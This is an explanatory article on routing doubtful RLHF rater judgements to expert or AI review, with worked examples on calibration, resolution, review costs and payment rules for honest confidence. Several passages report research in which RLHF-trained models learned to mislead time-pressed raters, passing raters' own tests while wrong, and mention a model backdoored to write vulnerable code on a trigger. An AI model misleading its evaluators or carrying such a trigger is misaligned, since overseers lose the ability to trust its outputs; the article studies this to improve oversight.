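# Routing low-confidence rater judgements to expert or AI-assisted review

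## What is routing by rater confidence meant to fix?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an AI model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that people approve. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, are usually paid and work under time pressure, and some of their judgements are wrong. Routing by rater confidence is meant to catch these mistakes before the developer trains on them. Raters state how sure they are of each rating, and the ratings they doubt are escalated, meaning they go to a second, more costly review.

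Many people still work as raters. OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to 404 Media reporting relayed in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Outlier, a platform of the data company Scale AI, tells its raters to read a conversation, evaluate two models' answers to the same prompt, pick the better one and justify the choice, according to the instructions in La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. Developers can do without raters where software can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that nobody can check by rule whether a story is engaging.

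### From a rating to a trained model

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. Three processes ran side by side. The model produced short clips of its behaviour. Contractors compared the clips in pairs, spending three to five seconds on the average pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the first model trained to maximise the reward model's score. With language models, raters compare written answers instead of clips and take minutes rather than seconds, but the loop is much the same.

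The reward model gives each output a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes how likely a rater is to prefer one output to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scored answer a chance of about 88%. Each new comparison shifts the scores to make the rater's choice more probable. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so when a rater picks a wrong answer, that answer's score rises just as a right answer's would.

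*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a rater under a time limit accepts it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers care about correctness, but training raises the score. Raters had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a computer program, while the gold labels (the answers that count as correct) came from readers without a time limit and from test suites. Commercial time limits can be harsh too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task and paid nothing for assignments that ran over.

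A false approval, meaning a rating that accepts an incorrect output, does more harm in RLHF than a mistaken answer does in an ordinary survey. Survey answers don't change what is being surveyed, and random mistakes largely cancel out. RLHF can also tolerate a good deal of random error. Christiano and colleagues built their reward model assuming that a person has a 10% chance of responding at random, and one contractor quoted by International Business Times Australia admits to sometimes doing so. Random ratings waste money and make the scores noisier, but they don't push the model in any particular direction.

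Patterned mistakes by raters affect what the model learns to produce. Wen and colleagues saw raters accept wrong answers that came with invented statistics. If raters tend to do this, the reward model scores invented statistics highly, even on prompts that no person rated, and the trained model produces more of them. Most training happens without human ratings. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. When raters wrongly approve a kind of output, it becomes more common. Wrongful rejections become rare because the model stops producing the rejected kind of output, though something of value may be lost. In the three set-ups that Wen and colleagues tested, RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely changed correctness.

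### The routing scheme

Routing filters a rater's judgements before they reach the reward model. The rater judges an output and then reports the probability that this judgement is right. If the probability is at or above a threshold the developer has set, say 75%, the rating goes straight into the training data. If it is below the threshold, the rating goes to a second reviewer, which may be an expert with more time, a critique model (an AI model that points out possible flaws for a person to check), or a verification tool such as a search engine or a test suite. The reward model then trains on the label from this review instead of the original.

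The reason for not sending every judgement to an expert is cost. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States to evaluate AI answers, and up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania. These are advertised maximums for different kinds of work, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a second opinion adds to the cost. It does show why a developer would want a cheap way to choose which judgements an expert reviews, and asking raters how confident they are costs almost nothing.

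Parts of the scheme have been used in practice. Contractors who rated Google's Gemini models could once skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in its subject. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report in December 2024, new guidance told them to stop skipping, rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not know. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "giving it to someone better", which is also the aim of routing. Google replied that ratings also cover things like style and format, and do not directly affect its algorithms. The episode therefore shows that the safeguard was withdrawn from evaluation work, but not that this harmed a trained model.

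Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA sorted tasks by subject before anyone rated them. Programmers rated code, people with relevant degrees rated science, and raters outside the coding pool could flag tasks that needed coding skill. This helps keep tasks away from raters who don't know the field, but it doesn't help a programmer who is unsure about one particular program.

The nearest working example of a confidence threshold is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that tested ways to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. Its experiment sent cases to people when an AI rater's confidence was low. Routing by a human rater's confidence relies on a different signal, so a good result for one method is weak evidence for the other.

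### How raters record doubt

Before a developer can route judgements by confidence, raters need a way to record how confident they are. The simplest way is a percentage scale. Wen and colleagues asked raters how likely the output was to be correct and offered five answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, counting anything above 50% as approval. This scale combines the verdict and the rater's confidence in one number. Someone who enters 0% is as sure as someone who enters 100%, and an entry of 25% is a rejection held with 75% confidence, so a router would have to use each entry's distance from 50%. The researchers also warn against reading the entries as true probabilities, because their bonus scheme deliberately discouraged the 50% answer.

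In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers set a separate threshold for each rater, above which they expected that rater's labels to agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. A single cut-off would have treated "fairly sure" as meaning the same thing from a cautious rater as from a bold one. This was very close to a routing rule, but the researchers used it to filter the data for choosing among reward models, and they didn't send the labels below the threshold for review. When they tried leaving low-confidence labels out of training, the reward model got worse. Those labels were less useful than confident ones but still helped, which is a modest argument for correcting them instead of discarding them.

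An "I can't tell" button is cruder than a confidence scale, but it distinguishes a tie from a pair the rater can't compare, which scales tend to blur. Christiano and colleagues let contractors prefer a clip, call a tie, or say that they could not compare the two. Their instructions for a simulated pendulum told contractors to call two fallen pendulums a tie, but to choose "can't tell" if a pendulum was off the side of the screen. They recorded ties as an even split between the clips and left incomparable pairs out of the data. The instructions also asked contractors to keep "can't tell" to a minimum. Eight years later, Jain and colleagues offered a "Can't confidently assess" option, which they asked raters to avoid if possible and counted as a wrong answer in the analysis. Such requests affect how willing raters are to report uncertainty, regardless of how uncertain they feel.

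Graded preferences are common in the training of large language models, but a low grade doesn't always mean the rater is unsure. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) had raters choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both a rater who is certain that two answers are almost equally good and one who has no idea which of two very different answers is right. Only the second needs an expert. Meta used the grades to set a margin in the reward model's training formula, which pushed the scores of clearly different answers further apart, and no grade led to a second review. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the reward model predicted the raters' choice 80.7% of the time for "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% for the lowest grade, where chance would give 50%. These figures measure agreement with raters,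 so they don't show how often the raters themselves were wrong.

Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), dropped the word "unsure" from the lowest grade and renamed it "marginally better". Meta trained only on comparisons given the top two grades. Anthropic had done something similar in 2022. Its paper, as quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' data practices, describes keeping only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest available and weighting them equally. Both companies discarded weak preferences without getting a second opinion on them.

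When raters can't express doubt, a developer can still infer some from their disagreement. Wang and colleagues used a six-step scale with no tie or unsure option, though raters could mark that neither response was valid. They gathered three to five ratings for each item, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the item if even those were too far apart. Raters from one supplier tended to give strong preferences, while those from another tended to give ratings near the middle of the scale. The researchers suspect that the first supplier trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though easier prompts may also explain the difference. If training is the cause, applying the same cut-off for preference strength to both groups would send far more of the second group's work to review, for reasons that have little to do with error.

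### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

A rating can be right or wrong, and the rater can be sure of it or not. Routing sees only the second of these.

| | Rater is sure | Rater is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating is right** | It goes into training at no extra cost. | It goes to review, which costs money and should confirm it. |
| **Rating is wrong** | It goes into training uncorrected. | It goes to review, which may correct it. |

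Routing improves labels only in the bottom right cell, where the rater was unsure and wrong, and only to the extent that the second reviewer does better than the first. In the top right cell, the original label was already correct, so the developer pays for reviews that usually change nothing and occasionally overturn a good label.

Routing a judgement to an expert assumes that the question has a right answer. Whether a program works does have one, but which of two summaries is better is less clear. In OpenAI's summary project, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time on the main comparison set, no more often than the hired raters agreed with them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without holding any settled view. That kind of doubt is worth recording, since current practice tends to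 treat the answer as a firm preference. But an expert may have nothing to correct in such cases, so routing makes most sense for questions of correctness.

The last cell, at the bottom left, is the confident error, and the value of the whole arrangement depends on it. The rater approves a faulty answer, feels sure about it and says so, so the rating clears the threshold and nobody looks at it again. A higher threshold would catch some of these cases but send many more correct ratings to review, and a rater who reports complete certainty would be caught only if every rating were reviewed. The cell's size depends on how much reported confidence differs between right and wrong ratings, but it is unlikely to be empty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert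 labels and retrieval of sources. Routing would use much the same remedies, but a rater persuaded by fluent prose has no reason to report the low confidence that would trigger them.

Outputs that produce such errors are often called misleading, which suggests a motive. Here the word means only that an incorrect output leads raters to believe it is correct. Wen and colleagues call their result "unintended", meaning that the developers, who had used ordinary rewards, data and prompts, did not intend it. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately produced bad behaviour, for instance by training a model to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Neither term implies that the model has or lacks anything like an intention.

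In their programming experiment, training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Raters checking programs themselves also wrote a few simple tests. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote. Selection for passing easy tests would be enough to cause this, without any intent to mislead. Whether the model intends to mislead makes no difference to routing, since a convinced rater reports high confidence either way, but it can matter a good deal for other safeguards. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, worked well on the model with the deliberately planted trigger but did little better than guessing on the one that ordinary RLHF had made misleading.

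## How good must confidence reports be for routing to pay?

Routing pays when the mistakes it removes would have cost more than the reviews do. That depends on how many of their wrong ratings the raters doubt, how often the second reviewer is right about the routed ratings, and how much harm a wrong rating does. The worked examples use invented raters and costs to show how these quantities interact, so they aren't evidence of how well real raters perform.

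### Calibration and resolution

Suppose Ana rates 1,000 outputs, says she is 80% sure of every rating, and is right 80% of the time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence reports are useless for routing because they are all the same. A threshold of 75% would send none of her ratings to review, and a threshold of 85% would send all of them. A developer with capacity for only 200 reviews would have to choose which ratings to review at random.

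Ben is also right on 800 ratings out of 1,000. He says he is 95% sure of 800 of them and gets 720 right (90%). He says he is 70% sure of the other 200 and gets 80 right (40%). Ben is overconfident at both levels, so his calibration is worse than Ana's. Yet the 200 ratings he is less sure of contain 120 of his 200 mistakes. He has resolution, meaning that his confidence differs between right and wrong ratings, and Ana has none.

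Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard way to separate the two. Score each rating by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right rating as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is the Brier score, and lower is better. If a rater uses several confidence levels, with N<sub>j</sub> of the N ratings at level s<sub>j</sub>, a share a<sub>j</sub> of those right, and a share a right overall, the score splits into three parts:

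$$\text{Brier score} = a(1-a) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (s_j - a_j)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (a_j - a)^2$$

The first part depends only on how often the rater is right. The middle part is the calibration error, and the last part is resolution, which lowers the score. Ana's score is 0.16 + 0 − 0 = 0.16, and Ben's is 0.16 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.14. Because the score combines calibration with resolution, a rater can improve it without becoming more useful to a router. If Ben learned to say 90% and 40% instead of 95% and 70%, his score would fall to 0.12, but he would still give his lower confidence to the same 200 ratings.

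A developer can also make that correction afterwards. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on an AI model's confidence scores, explains that refitting the scores within a group of items relabels the scale without changing the items' order. In its test, refitting the scores and using one cut-off saved about as much as keeping the original scores and giving each group its own cut-off. OpenAI did something similar for people in its summary project by setting a separate threshold for each rater. A developer with some gold labels can repair poor calibration this way, but not poor resolution, because the information was never in the reports. Relabelling can't help with Ana, for example, because her reports contain no order to preserve.

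### What signal detection measures add

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, offers measures of resolution that don't depend on how confident a person generally sounds. These second-order measures assess how well people tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, rather than how well they do the task.

The simplest measure is the area under a curve that plots, for each confidence level, the share of right ratings above that level against the share of wrong ratings above it. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen right rating has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana's area is 0.5, the same as guessing. Ben was highly confident in 90% of his right ratings and 40% of his wrong ones, which gives an area of 0.75.

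The area averages over every possible cut-off, but a developer will use only one. Suppose Carla doubts all 200 of her wrong ratings and also 400 of her right ones. Her area is 0.75 too. If the developer could afford 200 reviews, it would have to pick them at random from her 600 doubted ratings and catch about 67 mistakes, compared with 120 of Ben's. If it could afford 600, it would catch all 200 of Carla's mistakes but only about 160 of Ben's. The area is good for comparing ways of asking about confidence before anyone has set a budget, but after that the capture rate at the chosen budget matters more.

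Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes measuring resolution as the number of bits of information a confidence report gives about whether the answer is right. Ana's reports give zero bits, and Ben's give about 0.15 of the 0.72 bits needed to know for certain which of his ratings are wrong. The measure rises when people use more confidence levels correctly, so a developer can use it to calculate how much information is lost by offering raters only "sure" and "unsure".

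Meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, measures how much of a rater's grasp of the task is reflected in their confidence reports. Ordinary d′ measures how well a person separates two kinds of item, here correct and incorrect outputs, relative to the noise in their impressions. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would have produced the observed confidence reports if the rater's confidence had used all the evidence behind the verdict. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the verdict and the confidence report.

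The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ helps diagnose why a router performs poorly. Suppose a company's physics raters and law raters both have a meta-d′ of 0.7, so their confidence reports are equally weak. If the physics raters' d′ is also 0.7, their confidence is as good as their understanding of the task allows, and the remedy is more time or better tools for the rating itself. If the law raters' d′ is 1.4, their confidence reports leave out half of what they know, and a better scale or some training might recover it. Routing can still fail when the ratio is 1, because a rater who is guessing can't tell which answers are right by luck.

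*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large laboratory datasets in which people chose between two answers. The area under the curve and meta-d′ rose sharply when the task got easier, while the ratio changed much less. A developer who measures raters' resolution on easy practice items will therefore overestimate it for the difficult outputs that most need review.

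Rahnev also found that a person's score needs at least 100 trials to be reliable. Scores from odd and even trials correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. Even with 400 trials, scores from different days agreed poorly for most measures. Average confidence was much more stable, with a reliability above 0.86 at every number of trials he used. The day-to-day figures come from one dataset of 70 people, but they suggest that adjusting for a rater's usual level of confidence is safer than ranking raters by how well they recognise their own mistakes.

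### How many errors remain

Let e be the share of ratings that are wrong, c the capture rate, f the share of all ratings that the developer escalates, and h the share of escalated ratings that the reviewer gets wrong. The wrong ratings that nobody escalates stay in the data, and they make up e(1 − c) of the total. The reviewer replaces the escalated labels and gets some of them wrong, which adds fh:

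$$\text{remaining error} = e(1-c) + fh$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 ratings are wrong, and a reviewer errs on 5% of the ratings they review. If the developer escalates 200 ratings, the reviewer will make 10 errors whichever 200 they are, so the final number of errors depends on capture, the share of the wrong ratings that are escalated.

| Ratings sent to review | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reviewer's errors | Errors remaining |
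|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The 200 that Ben doubts | 120 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 200 at random | 40 | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| 200 that contain only 20 errors | 20 | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Reviewing only the ratings Ben doubts removes more than half the errors with a fifth of the reviews needed to check everything. If the 200 doubted ratings contain only 20 errors, reviewing them catches fewer errors than reviewing 200 ratings chosen at random would, and the area under the curve is about 0.44. This can happen if raters doubt difficult questions they answered correctly but feel sure about easy-looking ones they got wrong. Meta-d′ can fall below zero in the same way, which *Contested science*, a study of how people interpret evidence, describes as performance below chance.

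A better reviewer does little to make up for low capture. Even if Ben's reviewer never made a mistake, 80 errors would remain, because nobody sent those ratings to review. Raising capture from 60% to 80% with the same 200 reviews would remove 40 errors, while perfecting the reviewer would remove 10.

The formula is only as accurate as its value of h, which is easy to set too optimistically. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes perfect reviewers to study the effect of the threshold, and lists this as a limitation. Using a reviewer's usual error rate is also too optimistic, because ratings that one person found hard are often hard for the next. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people's majority verdicts were wrong on 19.4% of all sentences, but on 28.7% of those the AI rater was unsure about. The AI did worse than people on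 these uncertain sentences, getting 39.5% wrong.

A second opinion can even increase errors. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, used AI models to label how news articles treated particular people and organisations. On one Slovenian dataset, the 216 predictions about which the main model was least confident included 90 errors, about twice the usual rate, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. But when the researchers replaced all 216 predictions with a second model's answers, they corrected 24 errors and introduced 59 new ones. That left 125 wrong answers, so h was 58%, and the formula gives an error rate of about 22% for the whole dataset, up from 20%. Replacement helped on two other collections of news. The study tested a model's confidence and a model as reviewer, but with people too, a developer has to measure h on the escalated ratings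 themselves.

### When a review is worth its cost

Fewer errors don't by themselves make a review worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a rating is right, L the loss from a wrong rating, and k the cost of a review. Keeping the rating has an expected cost of L(1 − q). Escalating it costs k for certain, plus Lh for the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong. The developer should escalate when keeping costs more:

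$$L(1-q) > k + Lh \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L(1-q-h) > k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < 1 - h - \frac{k}{L}$$

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition for when a person should check invoices and bank statements that software has read. If a wrong rating costs 50, a review costs 10, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 10/50 = 75%. At 75%, keeping the rating and reviewing it each cost 12.50 on average.

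The threshold rises with the harm a wrong rating does. It is 90% at a loss of 200 and 45% at a loss of 20. At 45%, routing stops making sense for yes-or-no verdicts, because a well-calibrated rater who thought a verdict less than 50% likely to be right would give the opposite one. A fallible reviewer also lowers the threshold. With the original costs but a 25% error rate, review is worthwhile only when the rater's confidence is below 55%.

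The same reasoning applies to a whole batch. Without review, the 200 errors in the example cost 10,000. Escalating Ben's 200 doubted ratings costs 2,000 in reviews and leaves 90 errors worth 4,500, for a total of 6,500. Escalating 200 at random costs 10,500, so it removes 30 errors and still loses money. Reviewing everything costs 12,500. For escalation to beat doing nothing, the share of errors among the escalated ratings must exceed the reviewer's error rate plus the relative cost of a review:

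$$\frac{ec}{f} > h + \frac{k}{L}$$

Here the right-hand side is 25%. Since 20% of all ratings are wrong, the doubted ratings need to be wrong only slightly more often than the rest. With 200 reviews, routing must catch more than 50 of the 200 errors. If careful raters had made only 50 errors in 1,000 ratings, they would have to doubt all 50 for 200 reviews just to break even. The developer would then need to escalate far fewer ratings, and the raters' doubts would have to be much more selective.

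Calibration still matters because q is the real chance that a rating is right, and raters report only an estimate of it. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who says 90% whenever she is right and 80% whenever she is wrong. A cut-off at 85% would catch all her mistakes, but the 75% threshold would catch none. Confidence reports need good resolution for a useful cut-off to exist, and they must also be well calibrated for the cost formula to give that cut-off.

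Developers can use gold labels to decide where to set the cut-off, but a small sample leaves the right value uncertain. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with an AI judge that passed uncertain cases to a stronger model. Its rule required good statistical evidence that accuracy would not fall by more than two percentage points. With 96 labelled examples to set the threshold, the rule typically escalated 32% of cases. With 384, it typically escalated 13%, because it could safely accept more of the judge's own answers. Paying for more gold labels at the start can therefore reduce what a developer spends on reviews later.

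### From rejecting to deferring

The cost rule comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes this setting as one where declining has a fixed cost. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. This is the threshold formula with h set to zero. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) extends the rule to errors of different seriousness, so that the classifier should decline when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the cost of declining.

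*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are estimates with errors in them, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. The paper's tests used satellite-type images from several sensors, but the problem applies at least as strongly to the confidence percentages people report for their own judgements.

Chow's rule also simplifies by treating every declined case alike, when whoever decides those cases may be good at some and bad at others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) propose an alternative called "learning to defer". They imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, and a doctor who is even worse. Chow's rule would send these cases to the doctor because the model's confidence is low, but the patient is better off with the model's answer. The researchers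 prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the second decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag show that, when only accuracy counts, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They also allow for a cost of consulting the expert, which can vary by case. For raters, this means replacing the single h with the reviewer's error rate on the kind of output being rated. If a rater is unsure about a program in an obscure language and the only available reviewer errs on 40% of such programs, the threshold in the example falls from 75% to 40%, so the developer should keep the rating or find another reviewer.

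Much of this research trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialise in cases where the expert is weak. A developer can't retrain raters in that way, though it can choose which tasks they get. A simpler approach may be enough. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that passing cases on based only on the first model's confidence often works about as well as more elaborate methods, and examines when this fails. But a model computes its confidence the same way each time, so it is easier to set a threshold on that number than on a person's report.

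### Why false approvals need their own capture rate

A single capture rate doesn't show which kinds of error the raters doubted. Suppose Ben's 200 errors consist of 100 false approvals and 100 wrong rejections, and he doubts 95 of the wrong rejections but only 25 of the false approvals. His overall capture rate is 60%, but his rate for false approvals is 25%. Of the 80 errors that stay in the data, 75 are false approvals, which RLHF makes more common.

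Dina makes as many errors of each kind as Ben and also doubts 200 ratings, including 70 of her false approvals and 30 of her wrong rejections. Her overall capture rate is 50%, which is lower than Ben's. But if a false approval costs 100 and a wrong rejection costs 25, the errors Ben misses cost 7,625 and those Dina misses cost 4,750, so a developer who compared only their overall capture rates would choose the wrong rater.

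Different costs also call for different thresholds. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, recommends that anyone with calibrated probabilities escalate according to the expected cost of the decision, since one kind of error may be more expensive than the other. With the costs just given, and assuming that the reviewer's mistakes cost the same as the ones they replace, the threshold would be 85% for approvals and 55% for rejections. That puts more of the review budget into approvals, but it can't catch false approvals that raters are more than 85% sure of.

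Laboratory work suggests that confidence may work differently for the two verdicts. *I know that I know* reports that when people judge whether something is present, they are more confident in correct "yes" answers than in mistaken ones, but more confident in mistaken "no" answers than in correct ones. A rater who looks for flaws in an answer and approves it is in effect saying "no, I found nothing". If the laboratory pattern holds there, such a rater would be more confident in mistaken approvals than in correct ones. This is an inference from much simpler tasks, and a rater who looks for signs of quality instead might show the opposite pattern.

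Improving the raters' accuracy may not fix the imbalance. In a 2016 experiment by Maniscalco, Peters and Lau, people said which of two patches of visual noise contained a striped pattern and how confident they were. As they got better at the task, meta-d′ rose for one answer and fell for the other. A measure that pooled the answers would have hidden the fall. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* reproduces both changes in a simulation.

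Measuring capture separately takes many gold labels. The developer has to check a random sample of all ratings, including confident ones, because the escalated ratings include only the errors that were caught. In the invented example, one rating in ten is a false approval, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 20. If raters had doubted five of those, the estimated capture rate would be 25%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 40%.

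## What makes raters report or hide their doubt?

Routing by confidence works only if raters report the doubts they have, and what they report depends partly on how they are paid for it. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the bonus for each program depended on the rater's verdict and stated confidence. At 100% confidence, raters earned $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, the amounts were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always earned $2.

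If a rater thinks there is a chance p that the verdict is right, the expected bonuses in dollars are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{100\% confident:} \quad & 9p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 8p \\
\text{75\% confident:} \quad & 4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p \\
\text{unsure:} \quad & 2
\end{aligned}
$$

If p is the probability that a rater's verdict is right, claiming 100% pays more on average than claiming 75% whenever p is above 1/6, and more than answering "unsure" whenever p is above 1/8. A rater who has to call a program right or wrong can always pick the likelier verdict, so p is never below 1/2 and claiming 100% always pays best. A rater with no idea whether the program works can expect $5 for claiming 100% and $2 for answering "unsure". Risk aversion would make little difference. Even a rater who values going from $1 to $2 as much as going from $4 to $8 should claim 100% whenever p is above 0.46.

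The researchers point out that their scheme is "not a proper scoring rule". Under a proper scoring rule, people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The researchers meant to discourage 50% answers, which makes sense in a study of verdicts, but a router depends on those answers. Raters did sometimes report 75%, so the bonus wasn't the only influence on them. In the question-answering experiment, a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, whatever the stated confidence. Those raters had no financial reason to exaggerate or to think hard about the percentage, so confidence levels from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

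### Rules that reward honesty

The quadratic rule is a proper scoring rule that turns the Brier score into pay. To keep the same extremes of $9 and $1, the bonus for a stated confidence s could be 9 − 8(1 − s)² for a right verdict and 9 − 8s² for a wrong one. The expected bonus is then:

$$9 - 8\left[p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2\right] = 9 - 8p(1-p) - 8(s-p)^2$$

The rater's choice of s affects only the last term, which is zero when s equals p. A rater who is 60% sure expects $7.08 for saying so and $5.80 for claiming certainty. The table compares the two schemes when raters have only three levels to choose from, with the best-paid answer in bold.

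| Chance of being right | Study bonus: unsure | Study bonus: 75% | Study bonus: 100% | Quadratic: unsure | Quadratic: 75% | Quadratic: 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.00 | **5.00** | **7.00** | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 3.20 | **5.80** | **7.00** | 6.90 | 5.80 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 3.50 | **7.00** | 7.00 | **7.50** | 7.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 3.80 | **8.20** | 7.00 | 8.10 | **8.20** |

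Claiming certainty pays the same under both schemes, but the quadratic rule pays far more for the lower levels. The drawback is that a rater can collect $7 per program by marking every one "unsure" without reading it. Even if the developer cut the payments so that a confident mistake earned nothing, "unsure" would still earn three-quarters of the maximum.

The quadratic rule also assumes that people care only about their average earnings, but someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report a safer figure nearer 50%. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* avoids this problem by paying one of two prizes. The person wins the larger prize if the error in their report is smaller than a random number. An honest report gives the best chance of winning it, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

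In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. When participants had full information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. They were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the amounts. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), adds that the false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed this tendency, though it reanalysed the original data instead of running the experiment again.

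Although the participants were in a laboratory and weren't rating AI outputs, the results suggest that a developer should tell raters that honest percentages earn the most, and leave out the formula. If raters reported percentages too close to 50%, more correct ratings would be sent to review. The developer could use gold labels to correct a shift that all raters shared, but an uneven shift would also make doubtful ratings harder to tell from confident ones.

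### Paying for "I'm not sure"

Raters will find it easier to press an opt-out button than to state their confidence as a percentage, but they have reason to avoid the button if using it counts against them. Jain and colleagues scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. If a developer paid raters by that rule, guessing would earn them more on average than admitting doubt, because guesses are sometimes right.

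Some people hide their doubt even when their pay doesn't depend on it. In survey research summarised by Ghafouri and colleagues, people answered questions they had no opinion on because they wanted to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically.

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a payment rule that encourages workers to skip questions when they are unsure. The employer hides some questions with known answers among the rest and bases the pay on those. The worker starts with a small sum. Each correct answer to a hidden question multiplies the sum by 1/T, where T is the confidence below which the employer wants workers to skip. Skipping one leaves the sum unchanged, and getting one wrong reduces it to zero. In the paper's example, T is 1/2, there are three hidden questions and the worker starts with 10 cents, so the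 sum doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

Answering a hidden question multiplies a rater's expected reward by p/T, where p is the rater's confidence in the answer and T is the confidence below which the developer wants raters to skip. Answering therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above T. With T set at 75%, each correct answer to a hidden question would multiply the reward by 4/3. A rater who was 70% sure would lose about 7% of the expected reward by answering, and one who was 80% sure would gain about 7%.

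Shah and Zhou prove that only a rule that takes away the whole reward for one mistake can both reward honest skipping and pay the minimum to workers who get every attempted hidden question wrong. Suppose the minimum is zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly at the threshold T must expect the same pay for answering as for skipping, or people would start skipping at the wrong point. A worker who gets one hidden question wrong and skips the others earns nothing, so answering a second question with confidence T must also have an expected pay of zero. Since pay can't be negative, it must be zero whether the second answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step for the remaining questions shows that a worker who makes one mistake always loses the whole reward.

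The multiplying rule also discourages people from clicking at random. An employer could instead encourage honest skipping by adding up rewards, with full credit for a right answer and half credit for a skip. But a random clicker facing two options per question would then expect 40 of the 80 cents, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule. Someone who skipped everything would get the same amounts. Shah and Zhou prove that the employer can't cut the payment for skipping everything to zero, because people who were unsure about every question would then have to guess to earn anything.

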